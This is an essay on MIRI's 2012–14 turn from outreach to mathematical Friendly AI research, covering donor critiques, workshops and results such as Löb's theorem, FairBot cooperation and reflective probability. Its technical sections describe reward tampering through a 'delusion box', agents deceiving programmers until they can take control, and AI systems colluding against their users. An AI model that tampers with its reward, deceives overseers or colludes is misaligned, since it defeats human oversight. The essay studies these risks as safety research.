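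In July, Muehlhauser (2012) took up most of the remaining points in *Reply to Holden on the Singularity Institute*. He agreed that Friendly AI was extremely hard and that theory could only reduce the risk. He also explained that the Institute had done so little research because, until very recently, it had lacked the money and the people. A Friendly AI team would need at least a few million dollars a year and talented mathematicians who cared about the problem, and the Institute had spent its time building a movement that could supply them.

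Karnofsky found the replies thoughtful but remained unconvinced. In the comments on *Reply to Holden on the Singularity Institute*, he argued that an organisation with a broad mission has to be more impressive to deserve support, because donors have less to judge it by. If its mission were narrow, it could promise specific results and donors could see whether it delivered them. His example of a narrow mission was working out how to design provably safe goals for an AI without experiments, which is close to what the Institute would do in 2013.

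But the mathematical programme did not address his objection to theory without experiments. Neither the December 2012 newsletter nor the April 2013 announcement names his critique as a reason for the change, so it may only have added to pressure Muehlhauser already felt. The programme did promise the kind of output people had been asking for since 2011.

The critics also gave the Institute little help in deciding what to do instead. *Cynical explanations of FAI critics (including myself)*, a LessWrong post from August 2012, lists their proposals, which include computer security, better laws, uploading human minds, making people more intelligent and working on tool AI. A commenter asked for a one-page plan that said what the Institute would do first, how long that would take and what would come next. Another replied that nobody could write one before deciding whether the Institute should try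 to build a Friendly AI itself. The first commenter thought this vagueness was typical of failed projects, but a third thought it was just as typical of the basic research that led to thermodynamics and the transistor.

### From mid-2012 to April 2013

By then the Institute had already started to change course. In the outreach part of MIRI's *2013 in Review*, Muehlhauser dates the provisional decision to cut outreach to mid-2012, although the Institute's announcement of April 2013 presents the cut as the result of planning earlier that year. Singularity University, a Californian organisation that teaches people about emerging technologies, had offered to buy the Singularity Summit, and the Institute decided to negotiate. The cut depended on the sale, because the Institute would have kept running the conference if the sale had fallen through. The offer, as well as any conclusion about research,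 therefore affected the timing of the turn.

From 11 to 17 November 2012, Yudkowsky, Paul Christiano, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Barasz worked on a single problem in a workshop at the Institute's headquarters in Berkeley. The workshop was mainly meant to find out how large such a team should be and whether the problem was tractable. The organisers thought there was only a small chance of a significant result in one week, but the four developed a new probabilistic logic, which they thought was worth one to three papers.

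The sale of the Summit closed in December. MIRI set aside most of the proceeds for a "Friendly AI team", separate from the money for its daily operations and other programmes. It also agreed to change its name to avoid confusion with the buyer. MIRI had already moved its training in reasoning to a new organisation, the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR). In the December newsletter, Muehlhauser summed up twelve years of movement-building as "Mission Accomplished Well Enough to Pivot to Research". He thought that MIRI now had enough supporters to find qualified researchers among them, if it could afford to hire them.

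Between January and March 2013, the staff spent dozens of hours on strategic planning and consulted more than 20 outside advisers. In April, under its new name, MIRI announced that it would do less outreach and give priority to the mathematics of Friendly AI. It would spend only a minority of its research budget on strategic research, and little on expository work.

### Testing the reasons

One reason MIRI gave in its April announcement was comparative advantage. MIRI could have this in mathematics without being the best at it, if mathematics was where it could add most compared with other organisations. FHI at Oxford and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), a new centre at Cambridge, were taking up outreach, and MIRI could not match the prestige of their universities. In mid-2014 MIRI was still the only place that offered full-time jobs in Friendly AI research.

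There was less evidence that MIRI would do the mathematics well. The announcement said that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone to develop the technical side of Friendly AI. But Muehlhauser wrote in the Friendly AI part of MIRI's *2013 in Review* that its public research on the subject from 2000 to 2012 consisted of a few non-technical works, some philosophical writing on decision theory and three somewhat technical papers. Much of the recent progress on its approach to decision theory had come from a mailing list that grew out of a 2010 workshop, and mostly from people who did not work for MIRI. This is stronger evidence for the description of MIRI as a hub than for the ability of its staff. Few donors had the training to judge whether Yudkowsky could identify good mathematical problems, and in July 2012 he had told anyone not convinced by his writings that they should probably fund CFAR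 instead.

MIRI also expected mathematics to attract academic attention more easily than strategy would. Strategic research crosses several disciplines, involves speculation and depends on assumptions that many academics do not share. A mathematician with the right background can quickly understand a clearly stated problem and may enjoy working on it whether or not it matters for AI. Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medalist, commented on a draft of the November result within hours of MIRI posting it. This was good evidence that outsiders could understand the work, though commenting on a blog takes little effort.

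After a year of workshops, Muehlhauser was less confident that mathematicians could help without caring about AI. MIRI still thought that many of its problems could be framed as ordinary questions in logic, computer science or philosophy, and Muehlhauser had found earlier academic work related to every problem Yudkowsky had described. But people who treated the problems as pure mathematics could work on something very close to what MIRI wanted and still produce nothing useful to it. The workshops had introduced many researchers to the problems, but fewer than he had hoped had gone on to work on them independently. Leading researchers also complained that MIRI's work was not formal enough or would take too much effort to understand.

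Another reason was that good strategic research was hard to buy. Few people knew enough to contribute, and newcomers had trouble catching up because nobody had clearly written up most of the existing analysis. Expository research could have helped, but MIRI decided not to do much of it in 2013, partly because Bostrom was writing a book on superintelligence. By the end of that year, Muehlhauser had concluded that explaining finished strategic work was usually a better use of effort than doing new work, and that MIRI and FHI had an unusually large backlog to explain.

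The shortage of people who could do good strategic research did not clearly favour mathematics, because Friendly AI research also turned out to be hard to buy, for much the same reason. By mid-2014, MIRI had found that newcomers could contribute little at the workshops until they had better tutorials and more time with the problems.

The workshops did help with recruitment. Five workshops in 2013 drew a total of 35 researchers. Between June and December, MIRI received 227 serious applications for future workshops. It had so far judged 60 applicants promising, and 23 of them attended a workshop that year. About half of those 23 had previously had little or no contact with MIRI. Muehlhauser expected to hire two participants in the first half of 2014. But nearly all the participants were under 30, and only three were assistant professors or more senior. Muehlhauser wanted more experienced people,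 who would know the related results and how to write for journals.

The reason Muehlhauser gave in the conversation that Open Philanthropy published was that some insights about strategy come only from technical work. The November workshop supports this on a small scale. In a week, four people learned something about how tractable their problem was that they could hardly have learned by debating it. MIRI planned more small workshops, at about $5,000 each, before hiring many researchers, because the workshops were a cheap way to find out how to do such research efficiently.

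MIRI had learned less from strategic research. It found that its 2013 projects had changed its views only slightly, even on questions it had chosen for their importance, such as the future of computer hardware. Muehlhauser warned that producing evidence strong enough to double the odds on one important strategic question might take ten PhD theses' worth of work. He concluded that the field should recruit more people and try harder, because so much was at stake.

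However, MIRI mainly learned from the workshops how to do its mathematics. The workshops could not show whether the results would apply to the AI systems that people eventually built, which Karnofsky had doubted. If researchers learn about strategy by doing technical work, they could also learn about it from experiments on real programs. Wang had suggested such experiments in 2012 when he spoke of "baby AGIs", and the Institute's own 2007 plan had included them.

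### A division of labour

MIRI never stopped doing strategic research. In the April announcement, it said that Carl Shulman, a staff researcher, would spend nearly all of 2013 on it. While MIRI was planning the turn to mathematics, from January to March, its chief mathematical researcher, Yudkowsky, also spent most of his time on strategy, writing about how fast an intelligence explosion might go.

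MIRI published a good deal of strategic and expository work in 2013. It released four papers itself and wrote four more for journals, two of which were still under consideration. It also published 23 analytical blog posts and 16 interviews with experts. Some of the remaining output, including several book chapters, dated from earlier years. MIRI's staff spent more than 100 hours giving feedback on drafts of Bostrom's book, so they were helping with FHI's strategic research while leaving more of that work to FHI.

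At the end of 2013, MIRI had five full-time staff, and only one of them, Yudkowsky, was a researcher. Muehlhauser defended this ratio by arguing that good administrators were easier to find than Friendly AI researchers, and that they kept paperwork and fundraising away from the few researchers MIRI had. MIRI had reorganised itself around mathematics, but the change was small in absolute terms, with one full-time researcher and workshops attended mostly by people who worked elsewhere.

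### MIRI's own verdict

In his review of the year's technical work, Muehlhauser gave his subjective impression that MIRI had produced about as much public Friendly AI research in 2013 as in all its earlier years combined. The 2013 research included papers on decision-making, cooperation between programs and self-modifying AI, along with seven technical reports from the December workshop. He was not very surprised, since MIRI had never before tried to concentrate on publishing such work. He also believed that, counting unpublished research, Yudkowsky alone had made far more progress between 2000 and 2012. The clearest gain in 2013 was that other people could now read and criticise the work.

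The review of outreach was less favourable to the original plan. MIRI distinguished direct outreach, which tells people about the dangers of superintelligence, from indirect outreach, which introduces them to related ideas such as careful reasoning or effective charity. Muehlhauser gave or arranged a few talks on superintelligence, to audiences of about 15 to 50. He knew of donations that followed the talks at a conference on effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. He had no specific evidence that the talks at universities and technology companies had any benefit beyond keeping in touch with existing supporters.

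Indirect outreach seemed to work much better. Yudkowsky was writing *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a long fan fiction whose hero applies scientific reasoning to magic, and MIRI had given away more than 2,500 paperback copies of its opening chapters. When Muehlhauser asked new donors and researchers how they had first come across MIRI or its circle, they mentioned this story most often, followed by Yudkowsky's older blog posts on reasoning. Muehlhauser collected these answers informally, and they cannot show how many readers did nothing useful afterwards. But he found them convincing enough to plan for Yudkowsky to spend more time on fiction in 2014. Karnofsky had criticised the Institute for letting its main researcher write for a popular audience, and MIRI now had some evidence that this writing brought in donors and researchers.

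In *Our mid-2014 strategic plan* (2014), MIRI said that it had "tested and validated" its new focus and that it was time to expand. It planned to do even less public outreach, finish a few strategic projects, and leave most of the remaining outreach and strategy work to FHI, CSER, the new Future of Life Institute and others. It set a stretch goal of raising $1.7 million that year, mainly to support more Friendly AI research and more researchers.

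"Validated" is too strong a word. MIRI had made progress on many fronts and did not feel close to running out of useful work, which suggests that the problems were tractable. But MIRI had chosen the problems and was the main judge of whether solving them counted as progress. Fourteen months was also too short to test whether the results would make a future AI safer.

The plan also cites evidence that outreach was still valuable. In April 2013, MIRI had been unsure that more outreach would achieve much. A year later, AI researchers were asking what they and their students could do about the problem, prompted by the university centres' publicity and by conversations that Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, had been having at conferences. This supports MIRI's decision to leave outreach to people with more prestige, but not the idea that outreach had already achieved enough. MIRI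 was still developing the technical agenda these researchers wanted, and it planned to publish an overview of what it had so far.

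## Progress as turning philosophy into theorems

After MIRI gave priority to mathematics in April 2013, it still needed a way to judge whether that work was making progress. Muehlhauser described one later that year in MIRI's *From Philosophy to Math to Engineering*. In his account, people make progress on a vague question when someone restates it as a mathematical problem, and again when engineers can build something with the solution.

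His example was causation. For centuries, philosophers asked how anyone could learn what causes what, and some thought it impossible without experiments. In the 1990s, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and others showed that observations alone are sometimes enough. Suppose a lawn sprinkler runs on a timer that ignores the weather. Over a whole year, rain and the sprinkler are unrelated. But on days when the grass is wet, they are related, because if it hasn't rained, the sprinkler has probably run. When two unrelated things become related once you look only at cases of a third, the usual explanation is that both cause the third. Pearl's mathematics turns such patterns into general rules, and engineers have written software that applies them to a dataset in seconds.

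Muehlhauser thought that every part of the Friendly AI problem lay somewhere on the path from philosophy to mathematics to engineering. He also warned that people are much better at turning mathematics into engineering than at turning philosophy into mathematics "without leaving anything out". Ray Solomonoff's 1964 theory of induction shows how a mathematical theory can leave out part of a philosophical problem. Solomonoff defined an ideal predictor that considers every computable process that might be producing its observations, favours the simpler ones and drops those that the data contradict. Some very sophisticated thinkers concluded that he had solved the problem of learning from experience.

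Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, point out that Solomonoff's theory does not tell a real machine how to reason about its own place in the world. Solomonoff's predictor sits outside the world and receives one bit of information from it at a time. A real machine is part of the world it studies, and other things in that world can damage or change it. Muehlhauser feared that an omission of this kind could be fatal when people built the first self-improving AGI.

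### A reward maximiser and its reward signal

In many AI designs, an agent receives a number called a reward after each action and learns to collect as much reward as possible. People had long suspected that a clever enough agent would tamper with its reward signal instead of doing the task. In 2011, the AI researchers Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau turned this suspicion into a formal argument. They imagined a "delusion box" that sits between the world and the agent's senses and that the agent can program to show itself anything.

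A simple version of the argument uses only arithmetic. An agent has 1,000 steps to live, receives a reward between 0 and 1 at each step, and follows whichever plan has the highest expected total. If it does its task well, it averages 0.9 per step and ends with 900. If it spends 10 steps without any reward on programming the box to show a reward of 1, it collects 1 on each of the remaining 990 steps and ends with 990, so it chooses the box. In general, if honest work earns an average of *r* per step and the box takes *c* steps to program, an agent with *N* steps left does better with the box whenever *N* − *c* > *rN*, or *N* > *c*/(1 − *r*). In this example, the threshold is 100 steps. Whatever the task, an agent with enough steps left does better with the box unless honest work already earns the maximum reward.

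Ring and Orseau made the argument for agents with unlimited computing power, modelled on AIXI, an ideal agent that Marcus Hutter had defined by extending Solomonoff's predictor to choose actions. They compared four agents with different goals, each given a box that would show it whatever it chose to see. The agents designed to get reward, achieve a particular goal or predict their observations correctly all used the box. Only the agent designed to gain knowledge did not keep using it, because it learned nothing from seeing what it had chosen to see.

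The argument assumes that the agent understands what the box does, can keep running safely while using it, and chooses its actions by expected reward. Under those assumptions, better planning does not help, because a better planner is more likely to find the box. Soares and Fallenstein add that punishing the agent for tampering would only give it a reason to deceive its programmers until it was strong enough to take control.

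They conclude that designers should score an agent on what happens in the world rather than on what it observes. Hibbard had proposed something similar in 2012, with an agent that first learns a model of its environment and then uses the model to work out how good things are. But this creates a new difficulty. Suppose programmers want a machine to produce diamond, which they define as a certain arrangement of carbon atoms. If the machine learns a model of the world in terms of quantum physics, the model may contain nothing labeled "atom", and someone has to explain how the machine should find the diamond in it. Soares and Fallenstein listed this as an open problem.

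Ring and Orseau also left open whether training would produce a reward maximiser. A trained system might instead acquire habits that happened to earn reward during training. Researchers could test this possibility only once they had suitable trained models.

### Löb's theorem

The next two results both depend on a theorem that the logician M. H. Löb published in 1955. It concerns formal systems such as Peano Arithmetic (PA), a set of axioms and rules for proving statements about whole numbers. A proof in PA is a string of symbols, and a string of symbols can be coded as a number. PA can therefore make statements about its own proofs. Logicians write □φ for the statement "PA has a proof of φ", and PA ⊢ φ when PA does in fact prove φ. Löb's theorem states:

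If PA ⊢ (□φ → φ), then PA ⊢ φ.

The part in brackets means "if PA has a proof of φ, then φ is true". Anyone who trusts PA believes this about every φ, but Löb showed that PA can prove this statement only for those φ that PA can already prove. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, which invites mathematicians to work on the subject, stresses that the theorem is about what PA can prove about itself, not what people believe about PA from outside.

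This follows from Kurt Gödel's proof that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency. Suppose that PA proves "if φ is provable, φ is true" but does not prove φ. Now add "φ is false" to PA as an axiom. The enlarged system is consistent, because a contradiction would amount to a proof of φ in PA. But since φ is false in the enlarged system, that system proves that PA cannot prove φ, and therefore that adding "φ is false" to PA leads to no contradiction. It has then proved its own consistency, which Gödel showed to be impossible, so PA must be able to prove φ.

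### Why an agent cannot trust a copy of itself

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff applied the theorem to self-improving AI in a paper that MIRI released in June 2013. They asked how an agent could be confident that its successors would keep its goals. They spoke of agents that "tile". Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) explain in *Understanding Trust* that the word compares a property that repeats over time to tiles repeating across a floor.

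A hypothetical agent takes an action only if it can prove, in some system T, that the action is safe. It is considering building a successor that follows the same rule and uses the same system, but runs on a faster computer and can find longer proofs. The agent must first prove that building this successor is safe.

An agent that reasons in a formal theory T knows that its successor, which also reasons in T, will take an action only if T proves the action safe. To conclude that everything the successor does will be safe, the agent must prove in T that any action T proves safe really is safe. By Löb's theorem, T can prove this only about actions that it can already prove safe. The agent cannot prove it about the successor's actions in general, so it cannot approve a successor that reasons exactly as it does. MIRI named this difficulty the Löbian obstacle.

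The agent could avoid this problem by checking in advance everything its successor might do, but an agent that could do this would gain little from building a smarter successor. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff therefore required the agent to judge its successor without predicting each of its actions. They called this the Vingean principle, after the novelist Vernor Vinge, who had written about how hard it is for people to predict what a more intelligent being will do.

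The agent could also use a stronger system than its successor. If its axioms include a statement that T is trustworthy, it can approve a successor that uses T. That successor then needs a still weaker system for its own successor, and so on down the chain. An agent that started with a hundred levels could have a chain of only a hundred successors, which is not enough for a machine that people expect to rewrite itself indefinitely.

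Giving agents more trust leads to the opposite problem, which MIRI's researchers called the procrastination paradox. An agent has to press a button once, on any day it likes. Today it reasons that tomorrow's version will make sure the button gets pressed, so it does nothing. Every later version reasons the same way, so none of them ever presses it.

Demanding proofs makes more sense for a machine that rewrites itself very often than for people, who change their own habits and opinions without them. If each rewrite has a one-in-a-million chance of spoiling the machine's goals, the chance that at least one of a million rewrites will do so is about 63%. Soares and Fallenstein compare the problem to autopilot software, for which engineers often use formal logic because they want extremely high reliability.

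The Löbian obstacle also stood in the way of a goal that Yampolskiy and Joshua Fox had set for the field around the same time. In a paper on safety engineering, they called on scientists to develop AI systems that would provably keep human-friendly values through repeated self-improvement. Yampolskiy also wanted outsiders to be able to check the proofs. Outsiders can believe that T is sound, so they can approve a successor that the machine could not approve by itself. But they would have to approve every rewrite, and a machine that waited for them could improve no faster than they could review its rewrites.

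Yudkowsky and Herreshoff had found an obstacle to safe self-improvement for agents that act only on proofs in a fixed system. They had not shown that safe self-improvement is impossible, and no practical AI is likely to reason only from such proofs. Armstrong noted in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for agents that reason with probabilities. But Soares and Fallenstein report that similar difficulties arose in early attempts at probabilistic logic.

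More than a decade later, Demski and colleagues sketched positive results for agents that maximise expected utility. In the simplest one, the agent chooses its whole plan of behaviour at once, and the environment rewards only what it outwardly does. For any plan that includes self-modification, there is then an equally good plan that produces the same behaviour without it, so the agent has no reason to modify itself. Demski and colleagues found this unsatisfying because such an agent makes all its decisions in a single calculation and never has to trust a later version of itself. When they let the agent choose one action at a time, they had to assume that its choices would fit together well, which they called "a bold and unjustifiable assumption". They thought such theorems were still far from offering much practical advice.

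### Two programs that prove they will cooperate

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Suppose they get 2 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, so two players who reason this way get 1 point each when they could have had 2. The writer Douglas Hofstadter argued that players who know they think alike should cooperate even if they meet only once, since each can expect the other to reach the same conclusion. He called this superrationality. In a 2013 post, Muehlhauser described it as a philosophical idea that researchers seemed to have turned into mathematics "for the most part".

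The mathematical version replaces the players with programs that read each other's source code before they choose. Researchers had known since the 1980s that a program could safely cooperate with any opponent whose code was identical to its own. But two such programs defect against each other if one contains an extra space. A program could instead simulate its opponent to predict its choice, but two programs that simulate each other never finish.

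In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) studied a program called FairBot, which cooperates if there is a proof in Peano arithmetic (PA) that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. As long as PA proves only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with an opponent that defects, so no opponent can exploit it.

When FairBot meets another FairBot, both cooperate, as Vladimir Slepnev first proved in an unpublished draft. This result is much less obvious, because each program cooperates only if it finds a proof that the other will, so mutual defection seems just as possible. The proof works even if the two programs have different code. Let A be the statement "the first FairBot cooperates" and B the statement "the second FairBot cooperates".

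1. If PA proves A, then the second FairBot cooperates, because that is its rule. So □A → B.
2. If PA proves B, then the first FairBot cooperates, for the same reason. So □B → A.
3. A proof of "A and B" would give a proof of A and a proof of B. By the first two steps, both programs would then cooperate. So □(A and B) → (A and B).
4. PA can follow all of this reasoning, so it proves the statement in step 3. That statement has exactly the form that Löb's theorem requires, and PA therefore proves "A and B".

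Each FairBot looks for a proof that the other will cooperate, finds one and cooperates. Löb's theorem, which keeps an agent from trusting its successor, is also the reason they cooperate. In the successor problem, an agent needs a general guarantee that whatever it can prove is true, and the theorem rules this out. The FairBots need provability to imply truth for only one statement, that they both cooperate, and their code guarantees this by making them cooperate once they find a proof.

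The two programs do not both defect because FairBot cooperates when it can prove that the other program will cooperate. If each program instead defected when it could prove that the other would defect, and cooperated otherwise, the same four steps would show that they both defect.

*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) repeats the derivation to show that a pair of FairBots is also a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player can gain by switching to another program alone. With the payoffs above, a program that defects against FairBot gets 1 point, because FairBot defects too, while one that cooperates gets at most 2.

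Barasz and colleagues consider it a weakness that FairBot cooperates even with a program that always cooperates, when it could defect and take 3 points. They compare this to a person with a cold who infects friends to repay the virus for not making the illness worse. They therefore designed PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can also prove that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot, and defects against unconditional cooperators. The extra check needs a slightly stronger proof system, one that assumes PA is consistent, because showing that FairBot defects against a program that always defects requires knowing that PA contains no false proof that the program cooperates.

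But no program, including PrudentBot, can be the best possible. For any program, someone can write an opponent that defects against it and cooperates with every other program. Barasz and colleagues looked for a weaker sense in which a program could be optimal, but ran into several more obstacles.

FairBot as they defined it can search through proofs of any length. A real program has to stop somewhere, and in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016), Andrew Critch studied versions with a limit on proof length. If the limit is very small, neither program finishes any proof and both defect. Critch showed that they cooperate if the limit is large enough, although one might expect two programs with a limit such as 10^100 to search all the way to it, find nothing and defect. Ten years later, Levine still listed finding an explicit limit for a particular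 proof system as an open problem. Solving it could turn the result "from a possibility theorem into a budget".

Muehlhauser's warning about leaving things out also applies here. Hofstadter's players knew only that they thought alike, whereas FairBot reads its opponent's complete code, which is guaranteed to be genuine. Asked whether their results meant that sufficiently rational agents would cooperate, Barasz and colleagues answered "no, not yet", and they saw only a slight resemblance to the way people read each other. They also did not know how to handle games with several good outcomes, where the players have to bargain over which to choose.

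Solving these problems would also create a safety risk. Levine points out that AI systems able to read each other could cooperate against the people they work for, in ways that people could neither match nor detect.

### A system that knows its own probabilities

The fourth result, the probabilistic logic from the November 2012 workshop, addresses an old problem about truth. If a system can describe which of its own sentences are true, it can also form the sentence "this sentence is not true", which is true if it is false and false if it is true. Alfred Tarski used this to prove that a consistent system like PA cannot define truth for its own sentences. Christiano and his co-authors asked whether a system could do better by describing its own probabilities instead.

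Let P(φ) be the probability that the system gives to a sentence φ. The system's language includes a symbol for P, so it can form sentences about its own probabilities. The reflection principle states that for any sentence φ and any rational numbers *a* and *b*:

If *a* < P(φ) < *b*, then P("*a* < P(φ) < *b*") = 1.

If the system's probability for a sentence lies strictly between two numbers, the system is certain that the probability lies there. It can therefore know each of its own probabilities to any desired precision, but not exactly.

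The sentence G, defined as "P(G) is below 0.5", shows why this last qualification matters. What probability should the system give G?

Suppose that P(G) is below 0.5, say 0.3. It then lies between 0.2 and 0.4, and by the reflection principle the system assigns probability 1 to this. It must therefore assign probability 1 to the claim that P(G) is below 0.5. But G is that claim, so P(G) would have to be 1, which contradicts the assumption that it was 0.3.

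Now suppose P(G) is above 0.5, say 0.8. The system is then certain that P(G) lies between 0.7 and 0.9, so it is certain that G is false. But then P(G) would have to be 0, which is another contradiction. The same reasoning works for every other number above or below 0.5.

This leaves P(G) = 0.5. The system assigns probability 1 to P(G) lying between 0.49 and 0.51, or in any narrower range with 0.5 strictly inside it. But it assigns a probability of only 0.5 to P(G) being below 0.5, because that claim is G itself. From outside the system, we can see that P(G) is exactly 0.5 and G is therefore false, but the system cannot assign probability 1 to this. If it did, it would give G a probability of 0 and the contradiction would return. All that remains of the paradox is uncertainty within the system about which side of 0.5 P(G) lies on, a difference smaller than any margin of error.

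Showing that the reflection principle holds for one sentence proves little, because it could still fail for any of infinitely many others. The workshop's theorem is that some assignment of probabilities obeys the ordinary laws of probability and satisfies the principle for every sentence at once. The proof shows that such an assignment exists but does not construct one. It also describes a reasoner that handles infinitely many sentences and respects every logical relation between them, which no computer could do.

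MIRI's researchers hoped to use the result on the successor problem, because an agent that is almost certain about its own reasoning might be able to trust a successor that reasons the same way. Muehlhauser listed this as one possible path to a solution in MIRI's review of its 2013 research. But in 2014 Benya Fallenstein, a co-author of the FairBot paper and MIRI's later agenda, found that the procrastination problem can also arise in probabilistic logic.

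The theorem also does not show how a real machine should estimate the probability of something it could in principle work out. Soares and Fallenstein describe a box containing a complicated machine that drops a ball into one of two chutes. Ordinary probability theory covers someone who does not know which machine is in the box, but not someone who knows exactly how the machine works and has not had time to work out which chute the ball will take. Nearly all practical reasoning is like the second case.

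Later researchers made progress on this with a method called logical induction, which Levine compares to a stock market. The reasoner sets a price for each unproved sentence and revises it as more theorems are proved. The prices are good if no reasonably fast trading strategy can make unlimited profits from them while risking only a limited amount. This gives a precise meaning to being 70% confident in a theorem before anyone has proved it.

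### MIRI's technical agenda of 2014

Soares and Fallenstein's agenda was the overview that MIRI had promised in its mid-2014 plan. Each of the four results belongs to one of its main topics. Reward tampering comes under agents that are part of the world they model, FairBot under decision theory, probabilistic logic under reasoning with limited time, and the Löbian obstacle under trusting more intelligent successors. The agenda also has sections on making agents accept correction and on teaching them human values, but Soares and Fallenstein found fewer problems there that researchers could start on immediately.

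Soares and Fallenstein chose topics where they thought they could make progress straight away, few others were working, and a solution would help with safety in particular. They left out program verification, which they considered crucial, because plenty of researchers were already studying it. They also wanted problems that people could not safely leave to future AI systems. For example, a machine with a reason to deceive its programmers should not be trusted to work out how to remove that reason.

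Soares and Fallenstein accepted that extensive testing would be necessary but did not think it would be enough. In 2002, Jon Bird and Paul Layzell had described using an evolutionary program to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. The program turned the tracks on its circuit board into a makeshift radio that picked up signals from nearby computers. It would not have found this solution in a simulation that contained only the features its designers thought relevant. Soares and Fallenstein feared that a superintelligent machine would find loopholes far beyond this one, when mistakes could be catastrophic.

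Soares and Fallenstein argued that to be confident in a system, people have to understand exactly what problem it is meant to solve and why this particular system will solve it. The second part has to wait until someone has a system to examine, but work on the first can begin at once. Their example was computer chess. In 1836, Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, because no move follows necessarily from the position on the board. In 1950, Claude Shannon described an ideal player that searches the tree of all possible moves and replies. No computer could search the whole tree, but the idea helped programmers understand what their practical shortcuts were approximating. Soares and Fallenstein wanted to do the same for general intelligence.

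The comparison with chess makes the project look a little better defined than it was. Chess has fixed rules and an agreed definition of winning, so Shannon knew what his ideal player was supposed to achieve. Finding a definition of success for an AI acting in the real world was one of the agenda's goals.

### Was the theory premature?

Karnofsky and Wang had both thought it was too early for much useful safety work, and their objection applies to the theorems too. If nobody knows how AGI will work, a theory written decades in advance may describe the wrong kind of system.

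In its post on safety engineering, MIRI answered with examples of security research that had made progress before the threats appeared. A covert channel is a way for a program to leak information through something not meant for communication, such as how busy it keeps a shared disk. Researchers studied these channels successfully decades before anyone saw them in real attacks. Others were already designing encryption to withstand quantum computers, long before anyone had one powerful enough to break existing codes.

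These examples show that preparing decades ahead can work, but not how often it does, because MIRI picked successful cases. AI Impacts later set out to find past examples of early action on risks, hoping to learn how likely current efforts were to make a difference. MIRI's examples also involved dangers that researchers could describe fairly exactly. People who studied covert channels could examine existing computers, and cryptographers knew from mathematics what a quantum computer could do, whereas MIRI's researchers had to guess which features a future AGI would have. They did not claim to know whether early safety research would be as productive, but thought people should try some before ruling it out.

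A more specific objection is that people might build AGI from heuristics, methods that work well in practice without anyone fully understanding why. Such a system would have no list of axioms and might never prove anything, so a theorem about agents that act on proofs would reveal little about it. Soares and Fallenstein agreed that developers might reach superintelligence this way. But they doubted that anyone could then align the result with human interests, and they saw this as a reason to develop the theory first. In its safety engineering post, MIRI likewise wrote that ideal models of reasoning and cooperation were probably unnecessary for building AGI, but plausibly necessary for making it safe.

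This reply works only if the theory arrives in time and developers are willing to build systems it applies to. Both conditions depended on people outside MIRI, who had no obligation to wait for the theory. Soares and Fallenstein recognised that their work might prove irrelevant, but argued that making no preparations would be a much greater risk.

Besides work on theorems, the MIRI post recommends research on tools for inspecting AI systems and on when and why successful techniques work. This research could help with heuristic systems directly. MIRI still put most of its effort into abstract models, and argued that models which ignore the details of a program should apply to many kinds of software.

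The same generality makes the theorems hard to use. To apply a result about an agent's goals and beliefs to a system built from heuristics, engineers first need a way to find the goals and beliefs in that system. In 2026, Levine was still asking mathematicians for definitions of "goal" and "belief" precise enough to measure whether an AI system has any.

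## Who should do the work, as argued in 2011–14

An agenda like MIRI's needs people who can turn vague questions into mathematics and then answer them. When his organisation was still called the Singularity Institute, Muehlhauser wrote in the LessWrong post *So You Want to Save the World* that "the world must be saved by mathematicians, computer scientists, and philosophers". He advised most readers to give money rather than do research, and thought a generous banker could do more good than a researcher.

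Muehlhauser's list of open problems for capable researchers shows why he named three professions. It includes approximating ideal probabilistic reasoning on a real computer, which is a problem for mathematicians and computer scientists, and deciding whose values a machine should learn and who counts as human, which is a problem for philosophers. He admitted that few of the problems were precisely stated yet and that stating them precisely was part of the work. One reader thought he sounded very certain given how poorly defined the problems were.

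### Two kinds of expert

In 2013, MIRI's *AGI Impact Experts and Friendly AI Experts* described two kinds of experts the field was short of. AGI impact experts predict how AI will develop, how it will affect society and which actions would help. Friendly AI experts work on the mathematics of machines that people could trust.

MIRI took its test of expertise from the psychologist Anders Ericsson, who looked for reliably superior performance on representative tasks. Chess ratings reflect real skill by this test, because highly rated players are also better at picking the best move when a researcher shows them a position. A good reputation among colleagues is weaker evidence of skill, since Ericsson had found that recognised experts are sometimes no better than novices at choosing stocks, treating psychotherapy patients or making forecasts.

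MIRI thought Bostrom knew the arguments about AGI's impact well, and it gave little weight to a panel of AI researchers on long-term futures because none of the panelists was known to have studied those arguments. But it conceded that people who know every argument might be no better than others at anything more practical.

An impact expert's representative task is forecasting technological progress, and MIRI acknowledged that nobody had a reliable way to do this over the long term. Long-term forecasters lack the quick feedback that mathematicians get from checking a proof, and that Armstrong and Sotala had found important. MIRI therefore suggested that forecasters practise on questions that would be resolved sooner. They could state numerical probabilities, name events that would show which scenario was unfolding, compare their forecasts with group averages, and split distant predictions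 into parts that could be checked earlier. This would identify good short-term forecasters, though they might not do as well over decades.

Friendly AI experts had to produce new mathematics. MIRI also wanted them to predict from a set of equations what a machine built on them would do in the world, a skill that is harder to judge. Its example was Yudkowsky reading the definition of AIXI, Hutter's ideal agent. He saw that the agent would try to seize control of its reward signal, and that it might drop an anvil on its own head because it did not model itself as part of the world. He never wrote down a proof, but Ring and Orseau independently demonstrated both problems.

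MIRI admitted that this skill is hard to measure, but said that universities and hedge funds find talented mathematicians without an objective measure. The comparison is imperfect because a university can later look at the theorems its recruits proved and a hedge fund can look at its profits, but nobody could yet check who had understood AGI. Under MIRI's test, mathematicians had a clear advantage only in the part of the job least related to AI.

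### The search for "superhero mathematicians"

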